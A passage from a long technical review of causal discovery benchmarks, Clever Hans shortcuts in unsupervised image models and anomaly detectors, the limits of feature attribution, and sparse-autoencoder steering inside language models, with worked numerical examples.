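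Rescaling the variables does not remove all information about the causal order. In the chain above, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, whatever the units. The chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent, but someone familiar with such simulations could guess that causation runs towards the stronger correlations, and would be right more often than not. The guess works because of how people choose simulation settings, and rents and incomes need not follow the same pattern.

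### A light tunnel with five known inputs

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) moved the test to a physical device. The device, a light tunnel, is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarisers, a camera behind them and several sensors. The experimenters set the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. A method for causal representation learning has to recover these five inputs from only the images and sensor readings.

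Pixels brighten roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, because some light gets through even when they are perpendicular. Reflections off the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the picture, which shows the angle of each polariser. A supervised network trained on images labelled with the true inputs reliably recovers all five inputs from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

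The experimenters can also make the inputs depend on one another through any structural causal model they like. The graph among the causes is therefore artificial, although the process that mixes the causes into measurements is real. Gamella and colleagues note that the test can't assess assumptions about that graph.

They tried one method from each of three families. The most telling result came from the 2023 method of Buchholz and colleagues, which needs a separate intervention on each latent variable. It received 60,000 images: 10,000 without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one input.

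The score was the mean correlation coefficient. To compute it, the analyst pairs each recovered variable with a different true input, choosing the pairing with the strongest correlations, and averages their absolute values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order, sign and scale, and a score near 0 means the recovered variables have almost no linear relation to the inputs.

Gamella and colleagues ran the method on the real images and on images that a small neural network generated from the same inputs. The generated images look very similar to the real ones, but identical inputs always produce an identical image. Averaged over five random starts, the score was 0.891 on the generated images and 0.285 on the real ones. The inferred graph had two errors on the generated images, counting each extra, missing or reversed arrow. On the real images it averaged 7.6 errors, in a graph with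 only ten pairs of variables, and each random start gave a very different graph.

The suspected reason is noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera adds noise of its own. The relative strength of these disturbances changes with the polariser angles, so the noise is not simply a constant level added to a clean image. The method, however, assumes that the same latent values always give the same image. It also learns from the interventions by detecting shifts in the latent variables, and Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise may leave it with too little statistical power to detect them. The comparison supports this explanation because noise is the main difference between the two sets of images.

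The other two methods did about as badly on generated images as on real ones, so noise does not explain their failures. A method by Yao and colleagues compares several "views" of the same situation and extracts what they share. It recovered the LED settings from the images and the light sensors, but it could not isolate a polariser's angle from the images and the angle sensor. Although that sensor measures the angle almost directly, the network that processed the images failed to detect it. CITRIS, a method for sequences, also receives a record of which input the experimenters changed at each step. Even so, the variables it assigned to each input predicted that input with an average R² of only 0.12 on generated images and 0.09 on real ones, where 1 would be perfect.

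Gamella and colleagues first ran each method on the kind of synthetic data that its inventors had used, and the inventors of two of the methods helped get the code working. Even so, Gamella's team can't rule out that Yao's method or CITRIS would have worked with a different network or more data. They also stress that a method that fails on five inputs in a closed box will probably fail in messier settings, but that passing wouldn't show that a method works elsewhere.

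### Corporate decisions and an expert graph

Records like the ones institutions hold bring further difficulties. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 US public firms over 31 quarters. The possible causes are 71 types of corporate action, such as a personnel change or a plan to close a business, which a language model extracted from the firms' regulatory filings. The possible effects are 11 items in the firms' financial statements, such as revenue and current liabilities.

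Nobody had randomised these actions, so three annotators supplied the answers. Without seeing the data, they judged whether an accounting mechanism directly links the action to the item in each of 781 pairs. This gave 222 direct pairs, 429 that were not direct and 130 uncertain ones, which the study excluded from scoring. The labels are expert judgements, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

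For each action, the main score considers every pair of one item that the experts say the action affects directly and one that it does not. The score is the share of pairs in which a method ranks the directly affected item higher, so guessing gives 0.5. Six causal discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Plain cross-correlation, which only measures how an action and later values of an item vary together, scored 0.824. The researchers used the experts' labels to choose the best settings for every method, including cross-correlation, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

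Cross-correlation's lead is smaller than it looks, because the experts called some items direct far more often than others. A rule that ignores the firms' data and ranks each item by how often the experts called it direct for other actions scored 0.860. Comparing different actions on the same item removes the effect of these differences between items. Cross-correlation then scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579, with overlapping margins of error. Methods meant to separate causes from correlations thus did no better than a correlation, but this does not make correlation a good guide to causes.

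The records do contain relevant information. A simple comparison between firms that took an action and firms that did not scored 0.658, higher than it ever did on eight kinds of scrambled data, such as data with the dates of the actions shifted. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore measured what was getting in the way:

- Many actions are rare. By planting artificial effects in the records, the researchers estimated that an action must occur about 752 times for their test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Of the 71 actions, 40 occur less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.
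- Actions come in bundles. The typical action shares its quarter with another action by the same firm 89% of the time.
- Extreme values dominate. Even after trimming, 1% of the rows contribute between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares.
- Five of the 11 items behave much like random walks, so each further quarter adds little independent information.

They also made the problem easier by using the experts' graph to decide which variables to hold fixed. If that graph is complete and correct, an action with no direct effect on an item should become independent of it once all the item's direct causes are fixed. For items such as revenue and cash flow, this step lowered the score from 0.647 to 0.533. The associations between actions and the items they directly affect shrank, mainly because the fixed variables included other actions from the same quarter. Between 64% and 83% of the associations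 that should have vanished remained, depending on the version of the test.

The experts may have missed some causes, or there may be hidden common causes. A hidden variable that explained 1% of the remaining variance in both the action and the item could account for a typical association of this kind. The study is also limited because it covers only firms that existed throughout the period, and because one of the six methods was too slow to tune fully. But a benefits office would also have to expect rare events, bundled changes and unrecorded causes in its files.

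### What interventions and pretraining add

The theorems on interventions suggest that experimental data should help. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps in 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 with arbitrary equations, 100 that imitate operations such as healthcare or water supply, and 100 that follow scientific formulas. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a method's arrows that are correct and the share of the true arrows that it finds. If a system has 12 true arrows and a method draws 10, of which 6 are correct, the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, and F1 is about 0.55.

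Each method received either 1,000 observational rows, or 800 observational rows and 200 from interventions. Seven of the 18 methods could handle both kinds of data. Each cell shows F1 without interventions and then with them:

| Method | Type | Arbitrary equations | Operations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS | Graph search | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.23 |
| GIES | Graph search | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
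| IGSP | Graph search | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.16 |
| SDCD | Continuous optimisation | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| AVICI | Pretrained | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.41 |
| CauScale | Pretrained | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.28 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.47 → 0.53 |

The largest gain was 0.08, and IGSP got worse on two of the three groups. The theorems typically assume unlimited data, so these results don't contradict them. The systems with arbitrary equations have up to 100 variables, so 200 interventional rows leave very few for each variable. Those rows also replace observational rows instead of adding to them. More observational data soon stopped helping much. In a separate test on systems with 30 variables, the F1 of the strongest method rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with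 10,000. We would expect a plateau like this if the remaining errors came from graphs that observational data can't distinguish, although weaknesses in the method could also produce one.

That method was FoundCause, which had the highest F1 on observational data in all three groups of systems (0.62, 0.63 and 0.52). *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a neural network trained on simulated tables with known graphs, so that it returns a graph for a new table in one pass. Pretraining doesn't remove the limits on identification. The paper acknowledges that the training simulations act as a prior, so when several graphs fit a table equally well, the network's answer depends on those simulations.

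FoundCause has a smaller advantage on real data. In its developers' comparison on 14 real and semi-synthetic data sets, it had an average F1 of 0.531, against 0.516 for the best older method, and came first on only three. On 13 real tables in CausalArena, its F1 was 0.21, behind another pretrained model, CDFM, at 0.39. The two collections only partly overlap, and the "true" graphs for the real tables come from experts or from earlier researchers' inferences from experiments. Li and colleagues also warn that a pretrained model can do well on simulated tests merely because the tests resemble its training data.

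The two-column problem gives a cleaner test. A standard collection contains 102 real pairs of variables in which the direction of causation is known. FoundCause picked the right direction for 78 of them, or 76.5%. Giving less weight to pairs from the same source lowers this to 68.4%, slightly below the 69.8% of a specialised method. So real data seem to contain the kind of asymmetries that LiNGAM relies on, but FoundCause is wrong for roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs.

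FoundCause is much weaker at detecting hidden common causes. When Blöbaum and colleagues removed a random 15% of the variables from their 14 data sets, FoundCause's F1 for identifying pairs with a hidden common cause was 0.087, compared with 0.299 on simulations like those it was trained on. CDFM and the older method FCI scored even lower on these data sets. If disability affects both rent and earnings, it is a hidden common cause in data from a benefit form with no box for it.

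### Models trained only to predict

Language models learn from a different kind of record, because people often write about causes. Pearl places any system that only fits observed data at the level of association. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passively received data need not be observational.

Suppose a medical report says that researchers gave a drug to 500 patients chosen by lottery and a placebo to 500 others, and that 300 of the first group and 200 of the second recovered. A reader learns that P(recovery | do(drug)) is about 60% and P(recovery | do(placebo)) about 40%, without having treated anyone. A language model that learns to predict the text of such reports can learn the same figures. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data came from an intervention,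 even though the model only reads about it.

However, text mixes records of experiments with associations, mistaken claims about causes, and results that people reported because they were striking. Some researchers also object that a language model can only recite the causal knowledge in its training text and can't apply it to anything new.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this objection in an artificial world of five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal graph in each round. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate records of this behaviour, without acting itself during training. D never affected E, directly or indirectly, in those records, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test, where the network had to run its own experiments and then raise E.

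The network came close to the best possible result, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. It could not have taken the effect of D on E from its training data, which contained no such effect. It had learned a procedure for finding causes, and it got the facts about the new graph from its own interventions. Further tests showed that it needed to intervene at that point, rather than only observe.

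A similar test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In each round, the correct object was the odd one out in one feature (colour, shape or texture), and the model could change objects' features to find out which one mattered. The four worked examples it was given covered only two of the features. It also succeeded when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

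Explanations also helped when the training data alone could not show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on scenes in which the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so a network could have chosen correctly by any of the three. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape in scenes where no single object was unique in all three features.

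These worlds were small, with few possible experiments, and in the five-variable world the expert's method of exploring was easy to copy. Imitation can also fail when the expert acts on information that the learner never receives. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn from acting to develop more robust strategies, and they don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

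The outcome is different when the training data contain no interventions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of their positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include the distance. The same procedure found the correct law every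 time for a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

The network didn't need the law to predict well, just as Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses before Newton explained them with forces. The law would matter if something changed the system. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, we could calculate the planet's new path from Newton's law but not from an ellipse fitted to its old positions.

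Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Networks trained on sequences of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained some of these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had retained roughly as much information about the board as was needed to predict the next move.

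These networks were small by current standards, and each was trained on a single kind of data. The results show that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying law, but they don't rule out that training on prediction can lead to it. Vafa and colleagues mention work in which language models combined facts scattered across their training data and used the combined information in new tasks.

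*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead a network to one solution among the many that fit its data. Earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, fits this view, since it recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion already built in.

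## Experiments on image models and anomaly detectors

A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravitation at least uses the planets' positions, but other networks reach the right answer through something unrelated to the task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, gives the example of a supervised classifier that recognises pictures of horses mainly by a watermark.

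In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in models that learn without target labels. Their preprint, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examines two kinds of output: the similarity of two images and the anomaly score of a single image.

### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the output, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the first gets three quarters of its relevance and the second gets one quarter.

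A similarity score depends on two images at once. The network turns each image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the score is the dot product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. A printed letter in one image adds nothing to this score unless something in the other image goes with it. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore give the credit to pairs of features, one from each image. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on every entry Φₖ for both images and multiplies the results. The pair made up of feature i in the first image and feature i′ in the second receives

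R(i, i′) = Σₖ LRPᵢ(Φₖ(x)) × LRPᵢ′(Φₖ(x′)).

Suppose a network describes an X-ray by two numbers, Φ₁ = L + 3T and Φ₂ = L, where L measures a shadow on the lung and T measures printed text. Two X-rays both have L = 1 and T = 1, so the network represents each as (4, 1), and their similarity is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17. BiLRP attributes 3 × 3 = 9 of this to the two texts, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the two shadows, and 3 × 1 = 3 to each pairing of the text in one image with the shadow in the other. More than half of the similarity therefore comes from both images containing text.

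Here the parts add up to the score, and Eberle and colleagues prove that this always holds in networks of rectified units without constant terms. They also tested BiLRP on a network that counts matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the right explanation is known. BiLRP came closer to the true matches than three simpler methods, although they tuned one of its settings on the same task. On sports videos, it traced part of the similarity between successive frames of a footballer to a corner flag in the background.

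Such a result does not yet establish a cause of the output. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that relevance propagation divides up a score, while gradient methods measure how the score would respond to tiny changes. To find out whether the output would change without the text, someone has to remove the text and run the network again.

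### X-rays, trucks and fish

PubMedCLIP is the image model CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. The captions are not labels for any particular task, so Kauffmann and colleagues count the model as unsupervised. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, they combined two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 2,597 images from 1992 to 2015, all negative. The other, from GitHub, had 342 positive and 193 negative images from many sources.

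The researchers then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative test images, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 NIH images in the test set, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%). With so few images, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 20% and 60%.

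BiLRP suggested why the classifier often labelled negative GitHub images as positive. When PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-positive images as similar, it did so largely because of text printed on both. LRP showed that the classifier also relied on such marks, and that it used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Most negatives in training are NIH images, whose marks differ from those on the negative GitHub images.

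The source of an image is a confounder, because it affects both the printed marks and the chance that the patient has COVID-19. The marks therefore predict the disease in this collection, but removing them would not change whether a patient has it. Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the marks to see whether the classifier's answers changed, so the claim that text caused those answers rests on the attribution and on the pattern of errors. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) mentions a test of other COVID-19 classifiers in which Haynes and colleagues did alter the images, by covering the lungs. Some classifiers did just as well with the lungs covered, so they evidently didn't need them, though the test does not show what they used instead.

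The preprint does include a changed-input test for trucks. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the lower left corner. The researchers added a similar logo to all 400 photographs in a test with eight classes of truck. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of its errors were other vehicles classified as garbage trucks. Classifiers built on two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost at most 0.3 percentage points. Only the logo had changed, so it was a cause of CLIP's output.

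To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues intervened on the model itself, deleting the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Researchers carry out the same kind of intervention inside language models. After ten maps were deleted, accuracy was 85.0% with or without the added logo. It dropped to 81.2% in both conditions when 20 were deleted, so some of them evidently did more than help read logos.

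The evidence for fish is weaker. In photographs of people holding their catch, all three unsupervised models matched the people and largely ignored the fish. Accuracy with Barlow Twins was 75.6% on photographs with people, reweighted to balance the classes, against 81.1% on photographs without people. With SimCLR it was about the same on both, 78.6% and 78.4%. The preprint nevertheless describes SimCLR's result as a drop, because its accuracy on the full test set was 82.2%. These comparisons also use different photographs, not altered copies of the same ones, so other differences between the photographs may have affected accuracy.

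### An anomaly score and a change of resizing

For anomaly detection, Kauffmann and colleagues used photographs of manufactured products and materials, such as pills, bottles and wood. The training photographs show no defects. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, scores a new image x by its distance from the training images u₁ to u_N:

o(x) = −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)].

The term ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between two images. The exponentials give the nearest training images most of the weight, so the formula works as a soft minimum. A larger γ makes this minimum sharper.

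In an example with two-pixel images and γ = 1, the training images are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the new image is (3, 0). The squared distances are 2² + 1² = 5 and 2² + 2² = 8, so the score is −log[(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸)/2], or about 5.6. LRP first divides the score among the training images in proportion to their exponentials, which gives 95% to the nearer one. It then divides each image's share between the two pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The first pixel gets about 4.4 and the second about 1.2.

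The analyst can also split the score among frequencies. A "virtual layer" rewrites the image as a sum of patterns, from smooth to very fine, then turns it back into pixels, so the score stays the same. Two pixels allow only two patterns, their average brightness and the contrast between them. In the example, the average contributes about 0.5 to the score and the contrast contributes 5.1.

D2Neighbors detected defects well in five of the 15 product categories, with F1 scores above 0.9. Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. In the frequency analysis, this part came mainly from very fine patterns, such as wood grain or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

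The researchers then changed the software that shrinks the photographs. The old method picked out single pixels, while the new one blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine noise. The average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality improved. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Blending turns the new image (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from both training images. The score therefore drops from 5.6 to 0.5, and a defective item could fall below the alarm threshold. The F1 of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares image patches using a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

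Resizing alters the whole picture, so the drop alone doesn't show that the finest patterns were responsible. The repair by Kauffmann and colleagues tests this more directly. It blurs every image before it reaches the detector, in both training and use. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. These experiments are good evidence about what raised the anomaly scores, but they provide no information about what damaged the products, which might have been a worn tool or a bad batch of material.

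### Whether the method or the data is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects less to the data than to how the models learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and a printed word or a face often helps to identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, and representing that person is enough to solve the task, so the network can do well without representing the fish. D2Neighbors has no labels marking wood grain as harmless, and it adds up differences over all pixels however many photographs are collected.

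*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had already made this argument mathematically for a closely related detector. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and the soft minimum behaves like an average. The score is then roughly ‖x − x̄‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is the average training image. On photographs of wood with small holes, this detector gave a damaged piece a higher score than an intact one 94.7% of the time. But because the grain dominated the score, its explanations matched the true location of the damage poorly, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 (1 is a perfect match).

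The argument is more convincing for these detectors than for the image models. CLIP learned from a different collection of images than SimCLR and Barlow Twins, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data. The logo helped only because many photographs of garbage trucks happened to have one.

In pathology, models also pick up differences in how hospitals prepare their samples. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that large models of tissue images group them more by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. Of the models it compared, only Virchow2 placed images close together more by cancer type than by hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of these differences. The problem remains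 in newer models, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that none is uniformly robust. A doctor who uses such a model to search for similar cases may get slides that were scanned on the same scanner as the patient's, and any diagnostic tool built on the model can inherit the same weakness.

### Explaining clusters

The k-means algorithm puts each record in the cluster whose centre is nearest. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, rewrote it as a small neural network with exactly the same output, so that LRP can explain the result without any retraining. With two clusters, A and B, the evidence for B is

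f = ‖x − μ_A‖² − ‖x − μ_B‖² = 2(μ_B − μ_A)·x + ‖μ_A‖² − ‖μ_B‖²,

where μ_A and μ_B are the centres. With more clusters, the network takes a soft minimum over all the rivals of B.

Suppose the housing-benefit office clusters its claims by rent, in hundreds of euros, and household size. The centres of clusters A and B are (9, 2) and (14, 2). A three-person household pays 1,300 euros in rent, so its record is (13, 3). Its squared distances from the centres are 17 and 2, so f = 15. Household size is the same at both centres, so rent alone determines the assignment. This fully explains why the claim is in cluster B, but not why the household's rent is high.

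*EXALT* (2025) describes a common shortcut of training a classifier to predict the cluster labels, then explaining that classifier with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. This works with any clustering method, but it explains the classifier, which may rely on different features from the original clustering.

### How attributions fail

Detectors can also produce their own explanations. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, describes a detector that finds the directions in which a record stands out and uses them as the explanation. It detected anomalies about as well as 16 other unsupervised methods across 47 data sets. Its explanations were more accurate than those added afterwards by SHAP or by LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests explanations by replacing the highlighted part of a recording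 with the model's reconstruction of it, which should sound normal, and measuring how much the anomaly score changes.

A harder test is whether an explanation can locate a deliberately caused fault. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) collected 215 recordings of 171 measurements each from a data-storage system. During many of the recordings, they disconnected disks, cut off servers or stopped programs. For three of the best detectors, one unsupervised and two trained only on normal recordings, they ranked the measurements by contribution to the anomaly score. The rankings were hardly better than random at picking out the measurements of the components the researchers had tampered with.

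These rankings may still describe the detectors correctly. A failed disk can disturb measurements all over the system, and a detector may react mostly to those later effects. The ranking then shows which measurements raised the score, but an engineer needs to know which disk to replace. One way to look for the failed disk is to trace the outlier back through a causal graph of the system.

Attributions can also misrepresent the model itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which a feature that matters for the prediction gets a SHAP score of exactly zero. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) shows that variables highly correlated with an outcome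 can receive low importance, because they may add little to a model's predictions once it has the other variables. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a variable is unrelated to the outcome.

The reverse error also occurs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses "suppressor" variables, which improve a prediction although they have no association with its target. LRP, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all mark these variables as important. The results are for supervised models, but analysts use the same methods on unsupervised ones.

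For example, suppose a model predicts the weight of jam in jars of different weights. The best prediction subtracts the jar's weight from the scale reading, so an attribution method will attribute part of the prediction to the jar's weight, even though it is unrelated to the jam's weight. If the scale reads 500 grams and the jar weighs 200, the model predicts 300. Changing only the recorded weight of the jar to 250 lowers the prediction to 250. But if the jam is moved to a jar that really weighs 250 grams, the reading rises to 550 and the prediction is still 300.

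## Experiments on features found inside language models

Inside a language model, each word or word fragment becomes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, which the network updates layer by layer. Unlike pixels and rents, these numbers aren't quantities that people can readily name. A single entry in the list can respond to several unrelated things, so attributing an output to entry 212 would explain little. Researchers therefore look for a better set of variables first. Their most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which is itself an unsupervised learning method, trained on the model's activations.

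### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and saves the activations at one layer. An encoder turns each list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

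The matrices W and the constants b are what the autoencoder learns, and σ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α L(z),

where L is a penalty that keeps z sparse. The TopK version drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.

A feature is one entry of z together with its column of W_dec, which is a direction in the space of activations. The entry measures how active the feature is on a given piece of text, and the direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A person or another language model names the feature by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and describing what they have in common.

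Suppose the activations have two entries and a sparse autoencoder's decoder has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. The training objective favours 5d₃ because it needs only one feature. This objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction and doesn't take into account how the model later uses the activations.

### From finding a feature to changing it

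To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers usually rank features by how closely their activity correlates with it across many prompts. They then change the behaviour by steering, which adds a multiple of a top-ranked feature's direction to the activations, or by ablation, which sets the feature's activity to zero. Steering and ablation are interventions, the second level of Pearl's scheme, but the features are chosen using associations, the first level.

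Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured what this costs. Let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that the intervention makes. For small edits, the average effect is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the change in the output per unit change in each activation. The formula multiplies each component of the gradient by the size of the edit to that activation, adds up the products and averages the total over prompts.

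Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine α. In one of their examples, two activations x₁ and x₂ are equal on every prompt, and the output is x₂. The same observations would fit an output of x₁, or the average of the two. Raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed would change the output by 0, 1 or ½, respectively, but a regression of the output on x₁ gives a slope of 1 in all three cases. More generally, adding to F a linear term that is zero on all the observed activations leaves every correlation and regression unchanged. If the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never varied, such a term can give α any value.

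This happened almost everywhere in their experiments. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts per group. Activations in a group that small vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, so the result is partly due to the small groups.

With access to the model, researchers can calculate the gradient directly, in one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's score at the last position of the prompt. They used four public language models, each with a published autoencoder for one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They ablated one feature at a time and checked how often each method had predicted the sign of the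 change, leaving out ablations that had no effect:

| Model | Prompt–feature pairs | Gradient right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do worse than chance because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. It predicts no change for many features because they are active only at earlier positions in the prompt, which this probe doesn't cover. Probes that average over all positions nearly always predicted some change, but the sign of that change still disagreed with the sign of α for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of probe. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results.

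The gradient has limits too. When Guo and colleagues steered each feature by as much as its highest observed activity, α had the right sign for nearly all features. When they steered by five times that amount, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from α by more than half for most features.

The worked example uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A discovery method called FDFI, which scores features by importance while allowing for dependence among them, selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. In standardised units of log-probability, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to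 the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. So the feature with the strongest statistical evidence hardly affected this answer, while a much lower-ranked one had been making the right answer less likely.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that allowed only cases where gradient selection had outperformed FDFI. The same feature had a smaller effect for other countries, raising the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. On the Italian prompt, they also ablated two sets of ten features. The probability of "Italian" fell both times, although the gradient predictions for the individual features added up to a rise.

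### An audit with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, therefore used a toy network trained to compress 32 known features into eight activations and reconstruct them. The trained network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained autoencoders on the eight activations and paired each of the 22 true features with the learned feature whose direction was most similar. By the usual standard, a true feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each true feature on its own, ablated the learned feature paired with it and measured the network's output.

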